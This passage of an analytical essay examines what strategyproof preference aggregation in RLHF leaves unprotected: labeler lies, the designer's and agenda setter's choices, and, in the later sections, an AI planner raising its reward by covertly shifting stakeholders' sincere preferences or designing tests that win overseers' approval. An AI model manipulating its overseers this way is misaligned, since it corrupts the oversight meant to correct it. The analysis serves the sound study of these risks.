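# What strategyproof preference aggregation leaves open: manipulation by the AI system, the rule's designer and the agenda setter

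## Strategyproofness and the aggregation of preferences into a reward

Preference aggregation turns the preferences of several people into one collective result, as an election does for candidates and a committee does for budgets. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, mathematics and computer science, studies the rules for doing this. Developers of AI systems now face the same task when they train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, because people disagree and the training procedure needs a single score for each behaviour. A rule for combining such judgements is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a result she likes better by misreporting what she wants. This property is attractive for AI training because anyone who knows that her answers will shape a widely used system has a reason to distort them. Despite its name, it protects only against lies by the people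 who are asked.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its first step, a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that treats RLHF as a form of voting.

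From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, by which a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give an even split, a one-point lead gives the higher-scored response a 73 per cent chance of being picked, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the response the person picked and y⁻ the one she rejected. A pair adds almost nothing to this sum if the scores order it correctly by a wide margin, and a lot if they order it wrongly.

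The developer then optimizes the system's policy, meaning its learned behaviour, for a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, the new policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by half a point, the better one becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other with β at 1, and about 150 times as likely with β at 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor while the reward is being learned can grow large at this stage.

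The Bradley-Terry model does not represent disagreement between annotators. Suppose that 60 annotators out of 100 always prefer answer A and 40 always prefer answer B. The fitted gap between the answers' rewards is log(60/40), or about 0.4. A hundred people who each prefer A six times out of ten would produce the same gap, so nobody could distinguish the two populations from the comparisons alone. With β at 10 and an even start, the trained system gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time, which means that in the divided population 40 people are outvoted without being told that there was a vote.

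Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and complete freedom to set scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda scores, as the voting rule called the Borda count does. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a comparison option drawn at random from the menu, the set of options on offer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that this ranking arises even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

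A developer can test a chess program by counting its wins, but if stakeholders disagree about how cautious a system should be, no later measurement will show which of them was right. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, makes the same point about annotators, who can't be paid for "true" labels when there is no truth to compare the labels with. The developer can only go back to the stakeholders and ask whether they accept the reward, or the behaviour it produced. This endorsement vote uses people's preferences to test a reward that was itself built from preferences.

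Aggregating preferences to train or evaluate an AI system involves four roles. A *voter* reports preferences, for example as a paid annotator choosing the better of two answers or as a stakeholder naming a number. The *optimized system* is the AI system that developers train on the combined reports or judge by them. The *designer* chooses and runs the aggregation rule, which turns all the reports into one result, and so also decides who votes and how the rule represents the options. The *agenda setter* decides which options the voters compare, in what order, and what happens if they reject a proposal. Elections have the same four roles if candidates count as the optimized system, since they also adapt to whatever wins votes.

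### What strategyproofness means

Write Pᵢ for the true preferences of voter i, which the theory calls her *type*, and P₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else. An aggregation rule f is strategyproof if, for every voter i, every type Pᵢ, every set of reports P₋ᵢ and every false report P′ᵢ,

f(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ≿ᵢ f(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ).

The sign ≿ᵢ means "at least as good by voter i's true preferences". The line means that, whatever the others report, voter i gets a result she likes at least as much by telling the truth as by reporting anything else.

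Strategyproofness is valuable largely because truthful reporting is a voter's best strategy "whatever the others report", so she doesn't need to predict their votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) explains that this also helps the rule's designer. Since sincerity is best even for a voter whose beliefs about the others are wrong, the final decision depends on the voters' true types in the way the designer intended. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that under a rule that isn't strategyproof, voters have reason to spend their effort anticipating each other's tactics instead of thinking about the question.

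The inequality applies to RLHF with little change. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ranking with a labeler's expected reward from the trained policy. An and Du measure how far a rule is from being strategyproof using regret, a quantity from auction design. Regret is the most a participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay the same. Under a strategyproof rule, every participant's regret is always zero.

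Familiar voting rules can fail to be strategyproof even in simple cases. In an example from the lecture notes, three voters rank options a, b and c. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. The voters' true rankings are abc, bac and cba. Each option has one first place, so a wins, which is the third voter's worst result. If she instead ranks b first, b wins with two first places, and she prefers b to a.

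The Borda rule, which reward learning uses implicitly, is also vulnerable to strategic voting. In another of the notes' examples, with seven voters and five options, a voter whose last choice is about to win moves his fourth choice to the top of his ballot and gets it elected instead. The French Academy of Sciences tried the rule and dropped it because of this weakness, to which Borda, a member of the Academy, replied that he had meant his scheme for honest men.

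### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and two ways around it

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a rule that always picks exactly one winner, without using chance, is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite wins no matter what the others report. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any strict ranking of the options and that at least three options can win, each under some set of reports.

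The proof in the lecture notes shows where the number three comes in. Call a group of voters *blocking* if an option y can never win when every member of the group ranks some other option x above y. From strategyproofness, plus the requirement that every option can win, three facts follow:

- The whole electorate is blocking.
- If one divides the electorate into two groups, exactly one of them is blocking.
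- Where two blocking groups overlap, the overlap is blocking too.

If a blocking group is split in two, the second and third facts imply that one of the halves is also blocking. Repeatedly splitting the blocking half eventually leaves a single voter, who is the dictator. The claim about overlaps fails when there are only two options. Under majority rule with five voters, any three voters form a blocking group, but two such groups may share just one member, who cannot block anything alone.

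Adding randomness to a voting rule does little to avoid this problem. Gibbard extended the theorem in 1977 to rules that involve chance, and the strategyproof ones are lotteries over two unattractive kinds of rule. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) describes one kind as taking account of a single voter's preferences and the other as disregarding all but two of the candidates.

Two ways around the theorem matter in practice, and each drops one of its conditions. The simpler is to vote on only two options. A ballot for the option a voter likes less can only help that option, so she has no reason to cast it. With an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only strategyproof rule for two options that treats all voters alike and both options alike. An accept-or-reject endorsement vote is a vote on two options, so a voter who prefers the proposal to whatever follows its rejection does best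 to accept it.

The other escape is to restrict the preferences voters may have. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line, each voter has one best point on it, and she likes options less the further they lie from that point on either side. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948, and it suits quantities such as a tax rate. The restriction is severe. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of such conditions, gives the number of single-peaked rankings on a line of m options as 2 to the power m − 1, so eleven options allow only 1,024 of nearly 40 million possible rankings. Real people's preferences may also violate it. Someone might think that an AI system should ask permission either always or never, because people stop paying attention to a system that asks now and then. Her preferences have two peaks, so the guarantee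 does not cover her.

Where the restriction holds, the designer can ask each voter for her best point and choose the median, or middle, report. No single voter can gain by misreporting. The voter whose best point is the median already has what she wants. A voter whose best point lies to the left of the median changes nothing by reporting another point on the left. If she reports a point on the right, the median either stays where it is or moves right, away from her best point. The same argument applies to voters on the right, with the directions reversed.

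The median is one of the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. Moulin also showed that when preferences are single-peaked, voters cannot gain by colluding under a strategyproof rule.

### Five stakeholders and an AI planner

An AI planner draws up and carries out plans for an organisation. Its caution can be set anywhere from 0, where it acts on any plan that looks good on average, to 10, where it asks a person before every step. Five stakeholders must agree on a setting. Their preferred settings are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each stakeholder dislikes a setting more the further it is from her own. The designer takes the median of their reported preferences, which is 5, and trains the planner on a reward that is highest at 5 and falls with distance from it.

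The average would have been 5.2, nearly the same answer. But if the rule were to take the average, each of the five could gain by lying while the other four told the truth.

| True best point | Best lie under the average | Average after the lie | Gain in closeness | Median after the same lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 5 |
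| 9 | 10 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5 |

Under the median, the same lies have no effect in four cases, and in the fifth the lie moves the result away from the liar's preferred point. Other lies don't help either. If the stakeholder at 8 reports 4, the median falls to 4, which is one point farther from her preference than the result of reporting honestly.

Suppose all five stakeholders play the averaging game as well as they can. Their reports settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, which average to 5. That setting is reasonable, but four of the five reports are false, and anyone who took the reports at face value would wrongly conclude that most of the stakeholders have extreme preferences.

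The median also wins any endorsement vote against a single alternative. If the alternative is higher than 5, the stakeholders at 1, 3 and 5 prefer 5. If it is lower, those at 5, 8 and 9 do. Social choice theorists call an option that beats every other one-on-one a *Condorcet winner*, and the median is always one when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

In practice, voters may not see that honesty is safe. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that with three or more voters the median fails a stricter test, *obvious* strategyproofness, which requires the worst result honesty could bring to be at least as good as the best result a lie could bring. A stakeholder therefore has to work through the cases to convince herself. We will assume that all five have done so and that each reports her best point truthfully.

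The result can still end up far from 5 without any false report. The definition of strategyproofness varies one voter's report and holds her true preferences, the rule and the menu fixed, but someone other than the voters may influence each of these. If the planner's own advice leads the stakeholder at 5 to sincerely want 8, the best points become 1, 3, 8, 8 and 9, and the median is 8. If the designer announces that the lowest report wins, which is also a strategyproof rule, the result is 1. If the agenda setter offers only 9 and 10, all five stakeholders honestly vote for 9, and the vote is recorded as a unanimous endorsement.

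## What a strategyproofness theorem for reward learning holds fixed

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a particular RLHF method is approximately strategyproof, and they state their assumptions precisely enough that we can ask who might violate each one. In their model, the voters are k labelers, who each compare n pairs of behaviours. A feature map φ describes every behaviour by d numbers, for example how fast and how cautious it is. Labeler i's reward for a behaviour is a weighted sum of these numbers, ⟨θᵢ, φ⟩, where the weights θᵢ are her type. When truthful, she answers comparisons with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that her rewards imply. She misreports by answering as someone with different weights would. She wants the trained policy to have a high expected reward under her true weights, while the designer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the k labelers.

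### How one labeler can steer the result

Two existing methods for learning from people who disagree are Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the labelers' average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whichever labeler does worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two labelers and two possible answers to show that a labeler can manipulate both methods. They assume enough data to learn the reported weights exactly, so noise does not cause the problem.

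| | Answer a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Answer b, features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Labeler 1 is indifferent to the second feature. If she pretends to dislike it, answer a looks worthless to her, and the system learns to give b. Her true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

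Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off labeler doesn't prevent this kind of lie. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, MaxMin-RLHF picks a because it gives both labelers 1/2, while b would give labeler 2 only 3/8. If labeler 1 tells the same lie as before, a appears to give her 0, so the method switches to b.

A single labeler who lies can also harm the others far more than she benefits. Suppose one labeler cares only about a second feature, all the others care only about a first, and nobody cares about a third. Answer a scores 0.99 on the first feature and zero on the others. Answer b scores zero on the first, 0.1 on the second and 0.995 on the third. If the majority's weights sum to 1 and the lone labeler's weight is also 1, honest reports give a total reward of 0.99 for a and 0.1 for b. If the lone labeler claims to care only about the third feature,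 b's apparent total rises to 0.995 and b beats a. She gains 0.1, while the others lose a total of 0.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum that the limits on features and weights allow.

How much a labeler can gain by misreporting depends partly on what her answers can express. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers labelers who always pick the option with the higher reward. These labelers can misstate which option they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In this deterministic limit, ordinary RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. If labelers choose with some randomness, the result stays close to that rule as long as they are decisive on every query the deployed system will face. Near-indifference on even one of those queries weakens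 the bound on how far the result can be from the rule.

### The cost of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, requiring a method to be exactly strategyproof, limits it to at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case.

The proof turns elections into reward-learning problems. Each candidate becomes a behaviour with a feature of its own. A labeler's reward is 1 for her first choice, slightly less than 1 for her second, and close to 0 for everything else. A strategyproof RLHF method applied to these problems is also a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one labeler dictates the outcome or no more than two candidates can ever win.

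Dictatorial rules and rules confined to two candidates can both select a candidate with low total reward. Suppose that labeler 1 of five is the dictator, her first choice is everyone else's last, and her second choice is everyone else's first. Her first choice wins with a total reward of 1, although her second choice would have brought nearly 5. A rule confined to two candidates does even worse if all five labelers rank both of them near the bottom.

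Choosing at random among such rules doesn't help. In the proof, each labeler has a different favourite, but they all share the same second choice, which is one of many other candidates. Any dictator picks her own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. A rule that can only choose between two fixed candidates will rarely have the shared second choice as one of them.

This is a worst case, and it assumes that labelers' preferences could take any form. To avoid it, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive for labelers to lie.

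### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Their method takes its name from the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable. It has five steps:

1. Compute the MLE of each labeler's weights from her own answers.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights she reported with high probability. The region is wide in any direction in which the compared pairs hardly differed.
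3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median feature by feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score every policy by its reward under the least favourable candidate median.
5. Output the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee also assumes that the average features of the attainable policies fill a rectangular box. If every feature can range from −1 to 1 independently of the others, the best policy for a given set of median weights sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Each feature thus becomes a separate vote between two options.

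The median protects each of these votes against lies, as it does on the planner's caution scale. A labeler who wants a feature high can't make a negative median positive by exaggerating her weight. The method would therefore be exactly strategyproof if the designer could read the labelers' weights directly.

It is only approximately so because the designer has to estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an estimate may land on the wrong side of zero. A labeler with a weight of 0.1 on some feature might exaggerate it to protect its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration is harmless to the group, since it makes the direction of her preference easier to detect. For the lies that could matter, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

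gain from lying ≤ C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κᵢ is a *coverage coefficient*, which measures how well labeler i's comparison examples cover the features of the attainable policies. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the permitted gain. But the constant C can be large. In the proof, it grows in proportion to 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where L and B are the largest possible sizes of the feature vector and the weight vector. That factor is about 5 if LB is 1 and about 150 if LB is 5. When preferences are strong, the answers become predictable and therefore reveal little about the exact weights.

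A second bound implies that the policy's average reward also approaches the best possible as data accumulate. One part of the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/k) as the number of labelers, k, grows. The other part is proportional to k·√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to answer four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

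The first part depends on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their average, which happens in symmetric populations but not in lopsided ones. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. The median is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to −1 and the average reward is −0.34. Setting it to 1 would give +0.34, and recruiting more labelers from the same population would not close the gap. This weakens the claim about average reward but does not affect the bound on lying.

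### Who controls what the theorem takes as given

The bound on lying holds for any reports by the other labelers. Six other things stay fixed while the theorem varies one labeler's report.

| Held fixed | What the theorem needs from it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward weights | They define what counts as a gain | Optimized system, by influencing labelers |
| Comparison examples | They must cover the attainable policies well | Agenda setter |
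| Feature map | It must let weighted sums express every labeler's reward | Designer |
| Attainable policies | Their average features must fill a box | Designer |
| Panel of labelers | It must represent the population | Designer |
| Algorithm | It must be the one in the proof | Designer |

The system may have influenced the labelers' true weights, as when the planner's advice moved the stakeholder from 5 to 8. The theorem measures a labeler's gains by the weights she has when she answers, so it doesn't protect against such a change.

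The feature map limits what a preference can be about. Someone who wants an AI planner to explain its decisions can't give weight to explanations if the designer included no feature for them. Because the method takes the median separately for each feature, its result can also depend on which axes the designer picks.

The box assumption is demanding because real features often conflict. For example, a planner that asks permission before every step can't also be the fastest. Without the box, a labeler can manipulate the median even if the designer knows every reported weight exactly. In the two-labeler example, moving from answer a to answer b raises the first feature and lowers the second. Suppose three labelers with weights (0.6, 0.2), (1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4) judge the same two answers. The median weights are (0.6, 0.4), which make a worth 0.5 and b worth 0.45, so the system gives a. Labeler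 1 prefers b, which is worth 0.45 to her against 0.4 for a, while the other two prefer a. If she reports (1, 0.2), the median becomes (1, 0.4), which makes b worth 0.75 and a worth 0.7, so the system gives b.

The designer's choice of base model, training limits and output filters affects whether the box assumption holds. The mix of prompts also affects this, because the assumption concerns features averaged over the prompts the system will receive.

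Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the population whose preferences the system should follow. Whoever recruits the labelers decides whether that is true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process may select the labelers, and so affect which preferences the developer observes. For example, if the designer had invited only the three stakeholders who wanted the least caution from the planner, the median would have been 3 instead of 5, and each of them would still have done best to report their preference honestly.

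Finally, the theorem holds the algorithm fixed. It doesn't cover a designer who replaces the median with an average, or who adjusts the confidence regions after seeing which policy they favour. Some developers train the aggregation rule as a neural network and estimate regret by searching for lies that benefit the person telling them. An and Du warn that this search can miss the best lies, so a rule may appear strategyproof in training and fail against a stronger search.

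### How the comparison examples set the strength of the guarantee

Of the six items, the comparison examples have an effect that one can read straight off the bound, because they determine κᵢ. For each pair that labeler i compares, let x be the difference between the two behaviours' features. The matrix Σᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over her pairs, so its diagonal entries are the average squared differences in each feature. Then

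κᵢ = the maximum of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z) over all attainable average feature vectors z.

Suppose there are two features and the attainable vectors fill the square from −1 to 1. If the pairs typically differ by 1 in each feature, independently, then Σᵢ is the identity matrix. The maximum is at a corner of the square, where κᵢ = √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

If the agenda setter instead chooses pairs that still differ by 1 in the first feature but typically by only 0.1 in the second, the matrix becomes diag(1, 0.01) and κᵢ becomes √(1 + 1/0.01), or about 10.05. The permitted gain from lying grows about sevenfold, although the labelers' preferences and behavior haven't changed. Restoring the old bound would take about 50 times as many comparisons.

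A labeler can't do this herself because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues observe, κᵢ depends only on the items in her comparisons and not on how she answers. This protects well against labelers, but whoever chooses the pairs still controls the strength of the guarantee. Each labeler also has her own coefficient, so an agenda setter who gives different people different examples can weaken the guarantee for only some of them. A developer could also weaken it unintentionally, since drawing both answers in a pair from the same model may well produce pairs that hardly differ in some important respect.

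The coefficient is part of an upper bound on what a labeler can gain by lying. When it rises sevenfold, the theorem no longer rules out some larger gains, but a labeler might still have no profitable lie. The bound is cautious because it has to hold whatever the other labelers do. Ordinary guarantees about the quality of a trained policy only need examples that cover the best policy well. Here a lie might lead to any attainable policy, so the examples have to cover all of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the examples only need to cover the policy that results from honest reports if one asks only that honesty be a labeler's best choice when everyone else is honest too.

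Poor coverage can affect the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose all the labelers want the second feature high, but the pairs they compare barely vary it. The confidence regions for its weight may then extend to both sides of zero. Since the method scores each policy by the least favourable weights in those regions, it will keep the feature near the middle of its range.

### Payments for truthful reports

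Charging participants for their influence is another way to discourage lying. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible output. The provider announces in advance how it will combine the reports and what it will charge. It then trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from an initial model.

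Without charges, a group usually gains by lying about its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group places some value on every output, and more on some than on others, there is a lie that gives it a strictly better result than the truth, whatever the other groups report. For instance, it can understate the value of the output it likes least.

Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard device from auction theory that charges each participant for the loss her presence causes the others. The two-labeler example, without the penalty, shows how it works. When labeler 1 is honest, the system gives answer a, which is the best result for labeler 2, so labeler 1 pays nothing and keeps her reward of 1/2. If she lies and gets answer b, labeler 2 loses 1/2, and labeler 1 must pay that amount. This leaves her with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, half of what she gains from taking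 part honestly.

With VCG payments, the provider can train for the highest total reward without giving participants a reason to lie, which avoids the factor-of-k loss. But participants must be able to pay and must value rewards and money on a common scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Adding payments does not change most of what the theorem holds fixed. The groups in Sun and colleagues' model report complete reward models, so the formal definition includes no comparison examples for an agenda setter to choose. A group that learned its reward model from comparisons would still depend on whoever picked them. The model takes the list of groups and their true preferences as given. The provider supplies the initial model and picks the training rule, including the penalty. Under certain conditions the training rule essentially determines the payments, which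 limits how the provider can charge for a given rule but not which rule it adopts. The theorem is about whether the groups report truthfully and does not cover the provider's truthfulness.

Sun and colleagues mention a related scheme by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken that uses truthful rules to combine language models in advertising auctions. Kleine Buening and colleagues class both as schemes that use payments to align labelers' incentives, so the payments again affect only the incentives of the people who report.

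Other payment schemes reward annotators according to how their answers relate to their peers' answers, which can encourage honesty even on questions with no observable right answer. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose one called Acyclic Peer Agreement in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. Their model is broader in that annotators choose how much effort to make as well as whether to be truthful, though only annotators choose effort. The authors hope to prove that the scheme has the incentive properties they want.

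### Honesty and obedience

A mechanism designer might object that all this reflects a narrow choice of model. The theory also allows one to treat the agenda setter, the rule's designer or the optimized system as another player with its own aims, and then look for rules under which all the players behave well.

The theory is that general, and the economist Roger Myerson provided the framework. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson 1982) covers players who have private information and also take private actions. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007), his Nobel lecture, explains that a plan for such players must give them a reason to report their information honestly and a reason to carry out their part when others can't easily monitor them. He calls the second requirement obedience. His *revelation principle* holds that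 a trustworthy mediator could achieve whatever rational players could achieve in equilibrium under any institution, using a plan under which everyone does best to be honest and obedient.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write the requirement for a single agent as one inequality. The agent has type θ and reports a type to a principal. The principal then plays a strategy x and recommends an action a, choosing the two together with probability π(x, a; θ) if the report is θ. With V as the agent's utility, the plan must satisfy, for every true type θ and every false report θ′,

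Σ π(x, a; θ) · V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a; θ′) · maxₐ′ V(x, a′; θ),

where both sums run over all x and a. On the left, the agent reports truthfully and does as the principal recommends. On the right, she reports θ′ and then takes whatever action suits her best. A plan therefore has to withstand lies and disobedience in combination, and checking them separately isn't enough.

Suppose a designer hires an agency to supply the comparison pairs for training an AI planner. The agency knows whether hard cases are rare or common. If it says they are rare, it gets a small budget and instructions to supply easy pairs. If it says they are common, it gets a large budget and instructions to search for hard ones. Hard cases are actually rare, and the agency's payoffs are as follows.

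| | Supplies easy pairs | Searches for hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Says truthfully that hard cases are rare | 5 | 1 |
| Says falsely that hard cases are common | 7 | 3 |

The agency gets 5 if it reports honestly and follows its instructions. It gets 1 if it reports honestly but disobeys, and 3 if it lies but obeys, so lying or disobeying alone leaves it worse off. But it gets 7 if it lies and disobeys, by claiming that hard cases are common, taking the large budget and supplying easy pairs anyway. A rule that secured honest reports from every labeler would not prevent this, and the easy pairs might leave an important feature uncovered.

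In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson points out that collective choice, which includes voting, is a special case of his framework. Voters only report their preferences and have no hidden action to take, so a strategyproof voting rule only has to make honest reporting optimal, and it does this for voters alone. A mechanism covering the other parties would also have to make it worthwhile for the agenda setter to supply suitable pairs, for the designer to run the announced algorithm on the announced panel, and for the optimized system to leave the labelers' preferences alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model has no utility function for any of these parties, so it can't show whether they would do these things.

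Adding them as players also weakens the guarantee. A strategyproof rule makes honesty best whatever the other voters do, while Myerson's plans make honesty and obedience best for someone who expects everyone else to be honest and obedient. His plans also depend on a mediator who keeps the reports confidential. In his lecture, Myerson describes a sale in which the object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Under the best plan he finds, neither trader can expect to gain by lying if each reports in confidence. But if a seller who values the object at $0 learned beforehand that the buyer had reported $100, he could raise his expected profit from $50 to about $67 by reporting $80. In RLHF the mediator is the designer, who is one of the parties whose conduct is in question.

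Even with every party included, the players' types would remain fixed. In the model that Gan and colleagues restate, chance draws the agent's type from a known distribution, and no player's action can change it. The type determines how much the agent likes each outcome. To include an AI system that changes what a voter wants, a theorist would first have to decide whether the voter's earlier or later preferences determine what counts as a gain.

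## How the optimized system changes what voters sincerely report

An AI planner that advises the people who set its caution can influence the setting without anyone telling a lie. To see what a strategyproof rule guarantees in that case, let s stand for the planner's policy and write voter i's type as Pᵢ(s), meaning the preferences she has after dealing with a system that follows policy s. Strategyproofness then requires that, for every s,

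f(Pᵢ(s), P₋ᵢ) ≿ᵢˢ f(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ),

where ≿ᵢˢ means "at least as good by the preferences voter i has under policy s". Every strategyproof rule meets this requirement, because the original definition covers every type a voter might have and Pᵢ(s) is one of them. For the median, her preferences only have to remain single-peaked.

The same s appears on both sides of the inequality, so it compares two reports by a voter whose preferences the system has already shaped. It guarantees that the voter faithfully reports whatever preference the system has produced, but it doesn't compare the results of two policies.

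### One persuaded stakeholder

With the five stakeholders at 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the planner can move the median from 5 to 8 by persuading only the stakeholder at 5 to want 8. The new setting also passes an endorsement vote, beating 5 by three votes to two. Before the planner's advice, 5 would have beaten 8 by the same margin.

The planner could also have reached 8 by persuading the stakeholder at 3 or the one at 1, but that would have taken a shift of five or seven points rather than three. Persuading the stakeholder at 9 to want 10 would not have changed the result.

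The median limits what persuasion can achieve. If a system changes the minds of 2 per cent of a large electorate, the new median lies between the original 48th and 52nd percentiles, however extreme the new views are. This gives the five stakeholders little protection, because each is 20 per cent of the electorate and none has a best point between 5 and 8.

A planner trained on the median report gets the most reward when its behaviour matches that median, so it can gain by changing what stakeholders sincerely prefer. If it runs at a caution level of 8 while the median is 5, it can close the gap either by lowering its caution or by persuading one stakeholder to prefer 8. Persuasion raises its reward only if people report, or report again, after interacting with the system. In RLHF they usually do, because annotators judge answers that some version of the system has just written.

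### Preferences, information and mistakes

The stakeholder could have moved from 5 to 8 in several ways. The planner may have changed her preferences, so that she came to enjoy being consulted and now values it for its own sake. It may have controlled her information by showing her mainly plans that had gone wrong, so that she expects more benefit from frequent checks even though she values the same things as before. Or it may have exploited a mistake in her evaluation by asking questions that look careful but catch no errors, which she can't tell from a short trial.

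Aggregation theory starts from each voter's ranking of the options, so it records all of these as her type. They can be hard to separate in practice too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trained system may not represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately.

Some influence is also welcome. If the planner had shown the stakeholder a representative record of its plans, and she had concluded that 5 was too risky, most people would say that the vote had improved. Carroll and colleagues discuss covertness, meaning how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change her, as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Harm is another criterion, but it requires a baseline. A person's earlier self isn't an adequate one, because people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. The median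 is 8 in all these cases, and nothing in the reports distinguishes them.

### Evidence that the system designs

Economists have worked out exactly how much a persuader can gain by controlling the information that rational people receive. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report its full outcome to a judge. The numbers in that example also apply to a vote on an AI system.

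Suppose voters will approve a system if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, but they initially put the chance at 30 per cent. The system chooses the test they will use to judge it. Everyone knows how the test works, and the system can't hide or alter the result. Its best choice is a test that every good system passes and that a bad system passes with probability 3/7. The table shows what happens to 100 such systems, of which 30 are good.

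| Test | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Chosen by the system | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Half of the 60 systems that pass the chosen test are good, so a voter who sees a pass puts the chance that the system is good at exactly 50 per cent, and approves it. The system wins approval 60 per cent of the time without making a false statement, even though voters know that it picked the test to win their approval.

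The system can win these voters' approval at most 60 per cent of the time. A rational person's beliefs after a test must average out to her belief before it, which here is 30 per cent. A voter approves only if she thinks the system is at least 50 per cent likely to be good, and if more than 60 per cent of results persuaded her of that, the average would exceed 30 per cent. The system reaches this limit only if a voter who sees a fail knows for certain that the system is bad.

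The voters gain nothing from this evidence, because they make 70 correct decisions out of 100 with the chosen test, the same number as if they had rejected every system without seeing any test results. Approving a system after it passes is still a sincere vote, and at that point they could not do better by voting differently.

### When the voters disagree

A persuader can do more harm to a group than to a single judge, because it can win over different majorities with different evidence. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who designs a public test of a proposal and needs at least k of n voters to accept it. Any such threshold rule is strategyproof because there are only two options.

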